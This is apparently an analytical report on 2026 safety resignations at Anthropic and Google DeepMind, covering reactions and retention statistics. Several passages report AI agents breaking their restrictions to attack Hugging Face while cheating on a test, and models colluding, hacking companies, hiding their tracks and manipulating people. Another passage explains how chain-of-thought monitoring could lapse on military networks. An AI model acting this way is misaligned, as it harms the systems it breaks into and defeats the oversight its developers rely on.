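The charge against OpenAI is harder to check because it concerns what many people feel. Pachocki at least had thought about the stakes. On the Sunday before Coxon's thread, he wrote that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky, and that he favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. He also argued that researchers would need more powerful AI to make later AI safe. Coxon rejected this reasoning in his thread. According to a translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote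 that anyone who tried to speed through alignment should be extraordinarily confident that no better path existed.

### What he asked for

Coxon wanted the companies to slow down together. He thought that "warning shots" such as the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American labs to agree on a pace. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and thought that doing so might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In his WIRED interview he suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by agreeing on limits to recursive self-improvement, and that international agreements might follow.

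He ended the thread by asking researchers at the labs whether they wanted to start a "superintelligent RL run" without a rigorous understanding of the system's mind, as quoted in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. In reinforcement learning (RL), developers train a model by rewarding the results they want. This can produce very capable systems, but a model may learn to earn the reward in ways its developers did not intend.

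Nolan quoted Coxon asking other employees whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". She wrote that he called on them to follow his lead, which suggests that he wanted them to resign, but they could call for different conditions without leaving, as the people who signed the July statement had. Resignations followed at Google DeepMind later that month.

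### The colleagues who agreed with him

Coxon's most important factual claim was that those building AI sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives and senior researchers expressed fears in private that they toned down for the press. He named nobody, so outsiders could not ordinarily have tested this.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X the next day. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. In a further post, quoted by Queally (2026), he said he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

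The figure of more than 10 per cent is Hubinger's alone. Coxon gave no probability in his thread, and Anthropic has not adopted Hubinger's as a forecast. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* makes this distinction clearly, but it was easy to miss, partly because Hubinger wrote "we". The computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation, and the title of his piece, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, attributed the staff's posts to the company.

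Hubinger's window is also longer than Coxon's. His "within the next decade" runs to 2036, while Coxon's "by the end of the decade" means about 2030, so someone could agree with Hubinger and still think Coxon's date was much too early. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, was closer to Coxon on timing. According to The Washington Times (2026), he wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction "in the next few years".

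Marks stressed that he was speaking for himself. He said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, and that many staff "desperately want to slow down". He said companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Researchers, he wrote, had methods that could "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but no reliable way to align them. His statement is strong evidence that Coxon had not misunderstood his colleagues in his four months at Anthropic.

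The posts by Hubinger and Marks are weaker evidence of how common such views are. Both work on alignment, a field that attracts people who already take catastrophic risk seriously, and colleagues who disagreed had less reason to post. The July statement had far more signatures, including those of senior people at several companies, but it called for the option to slow down and did not commit signatories to a view about extinction.

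Lichtenberg also listed Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg described Benton as an Anthropic safety researcher, but Benton had left the company's safety team in late August to join METR, according to the Hindustan Times profile. Benton and Coxon had been on the same British Olympiad team, so Benton's support is less independent than it looks, though he could judge the account from direct experience of the company.

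Benton himself left quietly. He later wrote on X that AI companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human and that "we may not survive this". A safety motive is therefore plausible, but the profile does not quote him giving it as his reason for leaving. He might also have moved to METR simply because he wanted to evaluate models from outside the companies.

Hubinger and Marks shared most of Coxon's beliefs but kept their jobs, and the difference in their work helps explain why. Staying in pre-training would have meant helping to make models more capable, which Coxon had come to think was the problem, whereas alignment researchers who stay may help make them safer. His leaving and their staying conflict only if safety work at a lab also speeds up the race, for example by making more powerful models fit to sell or by reassuring the public. Coxon evidently thought the companies'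 good intentions did not settle the matter, but he does not call for safety staff to resign in the reported parts of his thread.

Anthropic was slower to respond than its employees. Neither it nor OpenAI immediately responded to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *Gambling with our lives*). Anthropic later told WIRED that it had consistently acknowledged the benefits and dangers of AI, and pointed to its research on how models reach their decisions. It also said that developers could benefit from legally enforceable ways to coordinate how they build and release powerful models. This is close to what Coxon wanted, which may be why the company disputed little. Anthropic did not explain why it should keep advancing until such a mechanism existed.

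### Why the post spread

Coxon's thread had over 90 million views within a day and over 150 million by 10 September. That was roughly 150 times as many as Sharma's post had in a similar period, and about 25 times as many as Jan Leike's had when he left OpenAI in 2024. These figures can include several views by the same person, whereas Huamani wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight.

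Lichtenberg offered two explanations. The first was public anger at the industry, especially over data centres. Opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026, about when Sharma left. By September, 64 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. Lichtenberg argued that Leike had written for a public that still hardly thought about such things, while Coxon had an audience ready to distrust AI companies.

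This probably helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Someone who worries about an electricity bill doesn't necessarily worry about extinction. Opposition to data centres was also already high in July, when more than a thousand employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", which had far less effect.

His second explanation came from research on how beliefs spread. In an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and they repeat it, so others hear it more often. In an information cascade, people stop relying on their own judgement because so many others seem to have made up their minds. Research suggests that small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first, can set off either process.

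Coxon told the Hindustan Times that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly amplified what he wrote. They included researchers at non-profits that had warned of catastrophe for years.

What Coxon wrote must have mattered too. Lichtenberg called Leike's post "nearly identical", but Leike had complained that OpenAI put products ahead of safety, while Coxon said that the people building AI expected it might kill everyone, which concerns every reader directly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hubinger's support made the claim "vastly more explosive", because a serving manager had confirmed what might otherwise have seemed like one man's opinion.

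None of this makes the warning more likely to be true. Lichtenberg pointed out that a cascade can amplify a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Sharma or Leike. What Hubinger and Marks wrote and the incidents of that summer are better evidence for judging the warning.

### The main criticisms

Fortune complained that Coxon's post left the public anxious and unsure what to do next, and faulted him in its headline for failing to answer the most essential question. This was partly unfair, since he had proposed coordination between companies and a temporary ban. But the proposal lacked detail. In *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, The Rundown AI pointed out that nobody knew who would agree to the ban, what it would cover, how anyone would enforce it, or whether it would last long enough for researchers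 to learn how to control the systems.

The scope of a ban would be especially hard to define. Making a chatbot better at programming improves a product that companies sell, and also makes the chatbot better at building its successor. A ban that covered both would stop much of the industry, while a narrower one would need inspectors able to tell the two apart. According to TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje*, Coxon told CNN that people in the industry would like an international body to require a reasonable pace, but feared that others would move faster and less safely in the meantime. He could reply that an employee can warn of a danger without having designed a treaty to remove it.

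Another objection is that nobody can test the estimates. The Next Web noted that personal probabilities for unprecedented events are not measurements, and that some serious researchers put the risk of extinction at effectively zero because they do not expect the leap in ability it would require. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and would lose money in a slowdown, though Huang could still be right.

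The usual reply is that many experts give similar figures. Nolan compared Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10 per cent chance when asked specifically whether losing control of advanced AI would cause such an outcome. Losing control is only one way AI could do so, so the second figure should not be higher, and the answers evidently depended a good deal on the wording. The survey questions also set no ten-year limit, so Hubinger's view is gloomier than the similar numbers suggest.

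Still, a rough estimate can be a reason for caution. If informed people cannot rule out a one in ten chance of catastrophe, it isn't safe to ignore that chance just because it is hard to measure. Their disagreement is a reason to ask for better evidence about what models can do and whether developers can control them.

Other critics questioned the motives behind the warning. Some thought AI companies exaggerated the danger to make their products seem powerful, raise their valuations and bring in rules that would favour the largest firms. Others saw Coxon's exit as part of a coordinated plan for stronger global regulation, promoted by some supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and effort. The profile confirms that people connected with groups seeking such regulation spread his message, and that some of those groups' funders have ties to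 the movement.

Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". The Axios newsletter *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) agreed, because its reporters had talked with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months and found them "increasingly spooked". Someone marketing Anthropic would also be unlikely to call it irresponsible shortly before it sold shares. The worry that rules would favor incumbents has more substance, because a ban on improving models would keep Anthropic and OpenAI near the top. That concern bears on how to write the rules, but Coxon could sincerely believe in the danger whoever gained from them.

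Both supporters and critics called him a whistleblower. He rejects the label because he revealed no company secrets, and he is right. He did not accuse Anthropic of hidden wrongdoing, and the views he attributed to its staff were close to what its executives had already said in public. He added that these people were more frightened than they sounded.

### Politicians and lab leaders

Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models, according to Lichtenberg. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Michigan, said changing AI labs' incentives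 was one of the defining political questions of the time.

The two governments that could do the most to slow a global race were unreceptive. Donald Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the United States needed, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". Any limit on American companies alone would have faced objections based on a fear that Coxon thought his colleagues exaggerated.

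Amodei said publicly that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, four days after the resignation, he wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right".

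Coxon may have caused the essay to come out sooner, but he probably didn't change Amodei's mind. In July, Amodei had already signed the statement with almost the same title, and OpenAI's Pachocki had argued for a slower pace two days before Coxon's thread. The thread made it much harder for the companies to treat the subject as a discussion among specialists.

The commitment on evaluators also had little to do with Coxon's main complaint. Evaluators inside Anthropic could tell the public if the company started to skip safety checks, which he feared it would do eventually, but they could not make it train models more slowly. Slowing down would require Amodei's other two proposals to succeed, and both depended on the rivals and governments whose behaviour Anthropic had given as its reason for racing.

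## Google DeepMind: from Geoffrey Hinton's exit to the resignations of September 2026

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on his employer. Over the next three years, the most visible protests inside Google DeepMind were about military contracts, and in 2026 some of the objectors resigned. In September, three people said publicly that they had left because they feared where AI was heading. They spoke up within weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, but one had left Google before he posted about it, and another probably had.

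| Person | Job at Google | Left | Reason given | Safety-motivated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI researcher | May 2023 | To speak freely about AI's dangers | Yes, narrowly |
| Geoffrey Irving | Safety researcher | By early 2024 | None known | Not established |
| Alexander Turner | Research scientist | Between late April and mid-July 2026 | Pentagon contract | Yes |
| René Mayrhofer | Director, Android platform security | Summer 2026 | Pentagon contract | Yes |
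| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist | By 5 August 2026 | None known | Not established |
| Josh Engels | AGI safety researcher | About 22 August 2026 | Risk of immense harm from AI | Yes |
| Bilal Chughtai | AGI safety researcher | Summer 2026 | Risk of catastrophe from AI | Yes |
| Robert O'Callahan | Engineer on chip-design tools | 25 September 2026 | AI progressing too fast | Yes |
| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer | By 21 October 2026 | Military contracts | Yes |

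### Hinton's reasons

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models. He had worked at Google for a decade. Ricker reported in The Verge that Hinton had quit to speak about the risks of AI, and that part of him regretted his life's work.

Some people took this as an attack on Google. Hinton corrected them on Twitter, writing that the company had "acted very responsibly".

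His reason for leaving makes sense even if he had no complaint about Google. If a serving Google vice president had said that the company's main technology might one day threaten humanity, journalists would have asked Google to explain, and some listeners would have suspected him of talking up its products. Hinton was 75 and his reputation did not depend on the company, so he could speak from outside without risking much.

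Hinton's praise for Google makes his exit hard to classify. It narrowly meets the definition of a safety-motivated departure because the work he regretted included his work for Google. Igor Babuschkin's departure from xAI to fund safety research just misses the definition, since he voiced no concern about the models he had helped build.

Hinton was less complimentary by 2025, when the company dropped its weapons pledge. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, quotes him as criticising it that year for "reversing its stance on military AI applications". He had long objected to military involvement in AI, and left the United States in the 1980s because he disapproved of military funding for the field.

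### The quieter years

Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at DeepMind, moved to the British government's new AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, and became its chief scientist. He made no known public complaint about Google. In October 2026 The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reported that Irving, by then the institute's former chief scientist, had put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50 per cent. That estimate doesn't establish why he left DeepMind years earlier, though he may already have been that worried. The government post also let him examine several companies' models, which would appeal to a safety researcher even without a quarrel with his employer.

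Ramana Kumar, who had already left DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there, signed the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024. Nanda was the only current employee of any AI company to sign by name, and he said he had no particular concern about his employer to report. Kumar's signature shows that he wanted stronger protection for people who raise concerns, but it is not evidence that he left Google over safety.

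Robert O'Callahan worried about AI for years but stayed at DeepMind. In *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter*, O'Callahan (2023) explained that he had backed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models because he thought it was very likely to do good, though he was not confident that a pause would happen or that it would solve every problem. By November 2025 he worked for DeepMind and believed that AI would "most likely be disastrous for humanity" (O'Callahan, 2025, *AI And Jesus In Late 2025*). He had just spent three weeks visiting the company's offices, partly to talk to colleagues about mass unemployment, human irrelevance and extinction.

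Staff organised more openly against military work. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of the lab, signed a letter asking it to end its contracts with military organisations, TIME reported. After Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, about 300 staff in London sought to join a trade union, according to the Financial Times. The best-documented resignations over military work came in 2026.

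### The Pentagon contract of April 2026

Turner's campaign began over immigration enforcement. In January 2026 officers of the US Department of Homeland Security killed two people, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department. While he was trying to persuade Google to stop, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop contract terms barring the use of Claude for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so that the military could use the model for any lawful purpose. Turner feared that Google would agree to similar terms.

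Turner thought Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen to one person it could not replace. He chose Jeff Dean, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, a rare public step for a Google executive.

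Turner also drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules. He proposed a review body that would advise Google's leaders privately. The company's AI staff would learn of any overrides in a yearly report. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told him to send the draft to two senior policy staff. Turner says they never gave him an assessment.

The legal brief may have slowed the deal. Turner quotes a March report in The New York Times that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract, Project Maven, after staff protests in 2018, and that the staff signatures added to their worries. But the press reported on 27 April that Google had signed the deal, and Turner resigned. He wrote that he was unemployed and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

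He objected mainly that the contract listed things the military "should not" do but did not bind it. Google defended the deal in similar language, telling Business Insider that it was proud to support national security and remained committed to a "consensus" that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (Mint's *Google promised never to build AI weapons*). A company can sincerely hold that view without having the power to stop a customer who disagrees. Turner acknowledged, though, that Google had stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review.

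He also linked the deal to loss of control over AI. Developers can read a model's "chain of thought", the notes it produces as it works through a problem, for signs of deception. Google cannot read those notes when the model runs on an isolated military network, and Turner expects that the military will not, by default, have people trained to do it. A model with harmful aims would then have weak supervision and access to powerful decision-makers.

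This argument depends on his guess about how Google supplies the model, since the arrangements are classified. Isolation also reduces some of the risk, because a model cut off from the internet has fewer ways to spread. Even so, Turner is unusual among those who left over military contracts in connecting weapons and surveillance with catastrophic risk.

His essay is strong evidence of his own motives but weaker evidence of other people's. He warned that readers could not check his descriptions of private conversations. He also inferred that Dean had never threatened to quit, because a threat would have led to some binding terms in the contract. But he conceded that the Pentagon would have refused such terms, so their absence is weak evidence of what Dean said in private.

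In a farewell letter on 18 May, René Mayrhofer told colleagues that he was a pacifist and could not be involved in "proactively harming people". As an Austrian academic, he also feared that Google's AI would "likely be used directly against me and mine". He complained that top managers had made the decision without any internal debate and had abandoned the company's climate goals. His exit counts as safety-motivated because he objected to the military's use of DeepMind's models, though he did not work at DeepMind.

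Dean left Google by 5 August. Turner praised him for honouring his pledge but noted that no public information tied the exit to the Pentagon deal. Dean's exit also came during a major restructuring, which followed delays to models and a string of prominent exits, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. According to a CNBC report summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*, many researchers were frustrated by their limited access to Google's AI chips, which the company was also selling to rivals such as Anthropic. Dean may have had several reasons for leaving, but without a statement from him, his motive remains unknown.

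### Josh Engels

Engels left DeepMind's AGI safety team around the third week of August to join METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. He explained the move on X on 12 September. According to The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that he had enjoyed his job and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI because of "how high I think the stakes are right now".

Like Coxon, he worried about recursive self-improvement (RSI), and he wrote that nobody yet knew how to make a model safe enough to take part in it. A flaw in the first model's goals could carry over into its successors, so in his view "a misaligned RSI loop could be catastrophic". Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* has the longest extracts from his post.

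As evidence, Engels cited recent reports of models colluding with each other, hacking into companies, hiding their tracks and manipulating people. He did not think any of these incidents was especially dangerous in itself, but he thought they showed that current models were "clearly not aligned enough" for anyone to start the process safely. The incidents are good evidence for that claim but weaker evidence for a forecast, because developers might correct such faults before they let a model build its successor.

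He saw a "terrifying chance" of "immense harm" within five years. He did not know the exact probability but considered it high enough to make this the world's most important problem. His claim was more modest than Coxon's, since "immense harm" could fall well short of extinction.

Engels wanted companies to pace development so that models did not become too capable for researchers to align, and to find out how aligned current systems are. At METR he plans to study how misalignment arises during training, whether existing remedies are good enough, and whether the field is on track to solve the problem. A company that sells models has an interest in the answer to that last question. DeepMind lost a safety researcher, but his work is now more likely to inform the public about more than one company's models.

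### Bilal Chughtai

Chughtai worked on AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind. On 14 September he announced he was leaving, writing that he had seen AI development at first hand and believed the technology "has the potential to kill us" (DNA India (2026)). He thought humanity might be running out of time. He presented the danger as a real possibility but gave no probability.

He first argued that AI systems had become far more capable since he entered the field in early 2022, while researchers still knew very little about how to train a model to want what people want. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reported that he saw the Hugging Face attack as a small preview of what a misaligned superintelligence might do. The comparison holds for the failure of control, since OpenAI's agents did get past their restrictions, but it gives little evidence about scale, because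 those agents were trying to cheat on a test.

Chughtai asked companies to slow their race, accept more transparency and coordinate on a pace that society could absorb. Dario Amodei had proposed something similar in his essay two days earlier. Chughtai planned to help more people find work on reducing catastrophic risk. If he succeeds, his departure could increase the total number of safety researchers.

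### Robert O'Callahan

O'Callahan, a New Zealander, worked on the tools that engineers use to design chips. Programmers know him for rr, a debugging tool that records a program as it runs and replays it. He joined Google in 2022. On 25 September 2026 he told colleagues he was leaving because his team's goal was to "make AI much cheaper and low-latency", which he did not think was good for people (Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'*).

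Computation is one of the main costs of building AI. A chip that halves the price of a calculation lets a company run twice as many experiments, or train a model with twice as much computation, on the same budget. Lower latency shortens the wait for each answer, which matters most when an AI agent takes hundreds of steps in sequence. Cutting each step from ten seconds to one lets an agent complete 3,600 steps an hour instead of 360. If such agents are doing AI research, faster chips speed up the research too.

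O'Callahan wrote on X that millions of people were helping to speed up AI, so his stopping would have only a small effect, though not zero, because some of his skills were uncommon. He had considered trying to influence events from inside DeepMind but thought the effect was not significant and that he could also try from outside (Infobae's *Un trabajador de Google abandona su puesto por temor a una IA* (2026)). He found it practically impossible to move to a Google project that did not speed up AI.

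Google can probably replace him, perhaps after some delay, so his case for leaving rested at least as much on conscience as on the practical effect. He told colleagues that, as a follower of Jesus, he could not ignore the consequences of his work. Someone who reasons this way can think it right to resign even if the chips arrive on schedule.

He called the risk of doom from artificial superintelligence real but uncertain, and thought this was alarming enough to make pursuing superintelligence in the near future "inherently irresponsible". This sounds milder than his 2025 blog post, but that post covered a wider range of disasters, including mass unemployment. He also wrote that he had seen no solid evidence that employees were exaggerating the danger to raise share prices or shut out competitors.

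O'Callahan wants his future work to be "unambiguously pro-human". He plans to keep maintaining his debugging software and to study whether such tools can help AI agents debug code. This plan is in tension with his reason for leaving, because agents that find bugs faster are also better at writing the software behind new AI models. He could reply that a small firm's debugging tools matter far less than a new generation of Google chips.

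### How much Coxon's post mattered

Engels had been gone for more than two weeks when Coxon posted his warning thread on 8 September. DNA India reported that Engels and Chughtai had resigned "within days" of the warning, which is wrong about Engels and probably wrong about Chughtai. Chughtai left in the summer, according to a Business Insider report relayed in *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026) on the Chinese site 凤凰网, and Financial Express dates his resignation to August.

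O'Callahan left afterwards, but he wrote that his exit had "nothing to do with" the recent resignations. He said he had chosen the date some time before because he was starting a long-planned backpacking trip with friends the following Monday. Nobody else has confirmed the date, but his blog shows that his fears were more than three years old. He might have wanted to avoid looking like an imitator, though he could more easily have said that Coxon, who was famous by then, had inspired him.

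Coxon's thread does seem to have influenced the announcements. Engels waited three weeks, then published a full argument four days after the thread, on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Chughtai seems to have been answering Coxon, who had written that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", in a passage quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Chughtai wrote that he "too" was extremely concerned and also used the words "earnestly believe". People often wait a few weeks before announcing a new job, so Engels might have posted something in September anyway, but it would probably have been shorter, and few newspapers would have reported it.

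Coxon therefore seems to have drawn attention to exits that had already happened. The summer's incidents better explain why people left, at least for Chughtai, who discussed the Hugging Face attack in his post. But they may not have been decisive for Engels, who wrote that the troubling reports had emerged "in the last few weeks", around the time he left or afterwards.

It is too early to know whether Coxon's thread will lead to more resignations. Mayrhofer wrote his farewell letter in May, and Turner expected his notice period to last until August. Someone who decided to leave Google in September might not be free to say so until the new year.

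### Google's response and the October resignations

Google declined to comment to Business Insider on O'Callahan's resignation. The reports on Engels and Chughtai in The Indian Express and DNA India included no reply from the company. None of the three had accused Google of breaking a rule or hiding a danger. O'Callahan seems to have left on friendly terms. In November, O'Callahan (2026) described in *Eyes Above The Waves* a hike with a group that included many former colleagues from Google's Auckland office.

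The next documented departures were over military work. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported on 21 October that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had resigned over the company's current military contracts, not out of fear of an AI apocalypse. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several tech workers about the same issue, including some who had recently resigned from DeepMind. Liguori gave her name and reason, so her exit clearly counts as safety-motivated. The others may count too, but outsiders cannot judge each case without knowing who left and what they objected to.

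## Why Anthropic and Google DeepMind had few public safety resignations before September 2026

Mrinank Sharma's exit in February 2026, five years after Anthropic was founded, was the first known public resignation from the company over safety. At Google DeepMind, the people who objected most openly before September 2026 left mainly over the Pentagon contract. By contrast, in 2024 alone, several safety researchers left OpenAI and criticised it as they left or soon afterwards.

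Nolan is probably right that Anthropic had largely escaped such criticism, but nobody publishes a full count of who leaves AI companies and why. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) lists prominent people who left over safety, but it can only include those Rai had heard of. *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) is an entry on Alexander Turner in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which relies on news articles and so misses any resignation that no journalist covered.

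The number of public resignations also depends on how many people speak out, which can differ a lot from how many leave for safety reasons. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 without objecting publicly. Two weeks later, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he explained that he had left because he thought AI companies were about to impose "an unprecedented level of risk on society". He had meant to write about it "at some point", and did so that week because of Jacob Coxon's resignation. Without Coxon's resignation, a count made in September would have missed him.

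### How many people leave

A company that loses few people will have few public resignations, whatever its staff think of it. The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. It measured how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported newer figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki compared how many people each company hired with how many left.

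| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Leaving each year, if the rate was steady | Hires per leaver (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | About 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | About 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

The third column is calculated from the second. If 89.4% of staff stay each year, about 80% remain after two years, because 0.894 × 0.894 ≈ 0.80.

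SignalFire's numbers cover everyone from recruiters to researchers, so the pattern among safety staff could be very different. People write their own LinkedIn profiles and may get the dates wrong. The Meta figure is for the whole company, since LinkedIn doesn't list its AI division separately. The two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much. When SignalFire updated its research three months later, Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were still so small and young that their retention was hard to assess.

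Fast growth inflates Zeki's ratio of hires to departures. Suppose two labs each have 100 researchers and lose 10 in a year. If one hires 20 people and the other hires 220, their ratios are 2 to 1 and 22 to 1, although a researcher was equally likely to leave either lab. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year and DeepMind's by 27%, so growth may explain much of Anthropic's lead. Changes in one company's ratio over time are more informative. DeepMind's fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, so it was losing more people for each one it hired.

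Neither firm recorded why people left, so both sets of figures would count a researcher who quit over safety concerns the same way as one who left to double their salary at Meta.

### How likely a quiet year is by chance

A year without public resignations proves little. In a hypothetical lab with 50 safety staff, 15% might leave each year, a rate between SignalFire's implied rates for Anthropic and OpenAI, and one leaver in ten might publicly state an objection. The expected number of public exits would then be 50 × 0.15 × 0.1, or 0.75 a year. Each person would have a 1.5% chance of making one, so the chance of a year with none would be 0.985^50, or about 47%.

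So this lab would have no public resignations in nearly half of all years, even if a tenth of those leaving were angry enough to speak. Changing the assumptions shows which of them matter most:

- If staff leave at Anthropic's implied rate of 11% a year, the chance of a quiet year is 58%. At OpenAI's 18% it is 40%.
- If one leaver in five speaks out, the chance is 22%. If one in twenty does, it is 69%.

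Plausible differences in willingness to speak publicly therefore matter more than the measured difference in retention. OpenAI's better-known departures came when its safety staff were leaving much faster than its staff as a whole. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and about 16 remained. Even if each of the roughly 14 who left had only a one-in-ten chance of speaking publicly, the chance that none would speak was about 23%. Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders did speak. If all three were among the 14, the rate was more than one in five.

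Several years without a public resignation are harder to explain by luck than one. Suppose the lab starts with 10 safety staff and adds 10 a year until it has 50 in its fifth year. Under the original assumptions, its chance of getting through all five years without a public resignation is about 10%. If Anthropic's staff behaved like those in the example, its long run without one was probably not pure luck. But nobody knows what share of the people who left would have spoken publicly. If it was one in thirty, five years without a public resignation would be about as likely as not.

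This arithmetic also assumes that each person decides independently. Resignations come in clusters because colleagues read the same internal news, know each other, and may be waiting for the same shares to vest. The incidents of summer 2026 alarmed staff at several labs at once. Coxon's thread then gave others a reason to explain themselves while reporters were paying attention, and Benton's essay is direct evidence of that effect.

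Clustering makes both quiet years and years with several exits much more likely. Suppose the average stays at 0.75 public exits a year. If people decide independently, a year has a 47% chance of no exits and about a 4% chance of three or more. If exits always come three at a time, in one year out of four, those chances rise to 75% and 25%. So the lack of public resignations before September 2026 is weaker evidence that staff were content, and the group of resignations that followed is weaker evidence that they all lost faith at the same moment.

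### Better conduct

The most flattering explanation is that Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave their staff less to object to. If so, we would expect departing staff to speak well of their employer, and resignations to rise when its conduct gets worse.

The evidence on Anthropic fits the first prediction fairly well. Coxon called it much more responsible than his other employer, though he accused both of gambling with people's lives. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as from Anthropic to OpenAI, though people change jobs for many reasons.

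The second prediction fits the evidence poorly. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and nobody is known to have resigned over it. Google abandoned its ban on weapons work a year earlier. DeepMind staff responded by trying to unionise, and the documented resignations came only after Google signed the Pentagon contract in 2026. Employees evidently tolerate a good deal before they leave, so a lack of resignations is weak evidence against small or gradual changes in conduct.

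Outsiders may also give Anthropic too much credit for avoiding an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had broken into real systems too, and Benton thought the difference was "partly a matter of luck."

### Who joins in the first place

Who joins Anthropic better explains why it had few public safety resignations. Its founders had left OpenAI, and many of their recruits came from there too. Someone who thinks nobody should build powerful AI is unlikely to apply. Most people who do join broadly accept that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, and that it is better for careful developers to be at the frontier, where they can study the most capable models and influence rules and competitors. They also accept that staying there requires building such models.

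For someone who believes this, evidence that AI is dangerous is not a reason to leave and may even be a reason to stay, because the worse the danger, the more it matters which company develops advanced AI first. This explains how Evan Hubinger could publicly put the risk of AI killing everyone above 10% and keep his job. It may also explain why some people left quietly, since someone who thinks Anthropic is the least bad AI company may not want to say anything that helps OpenAI.

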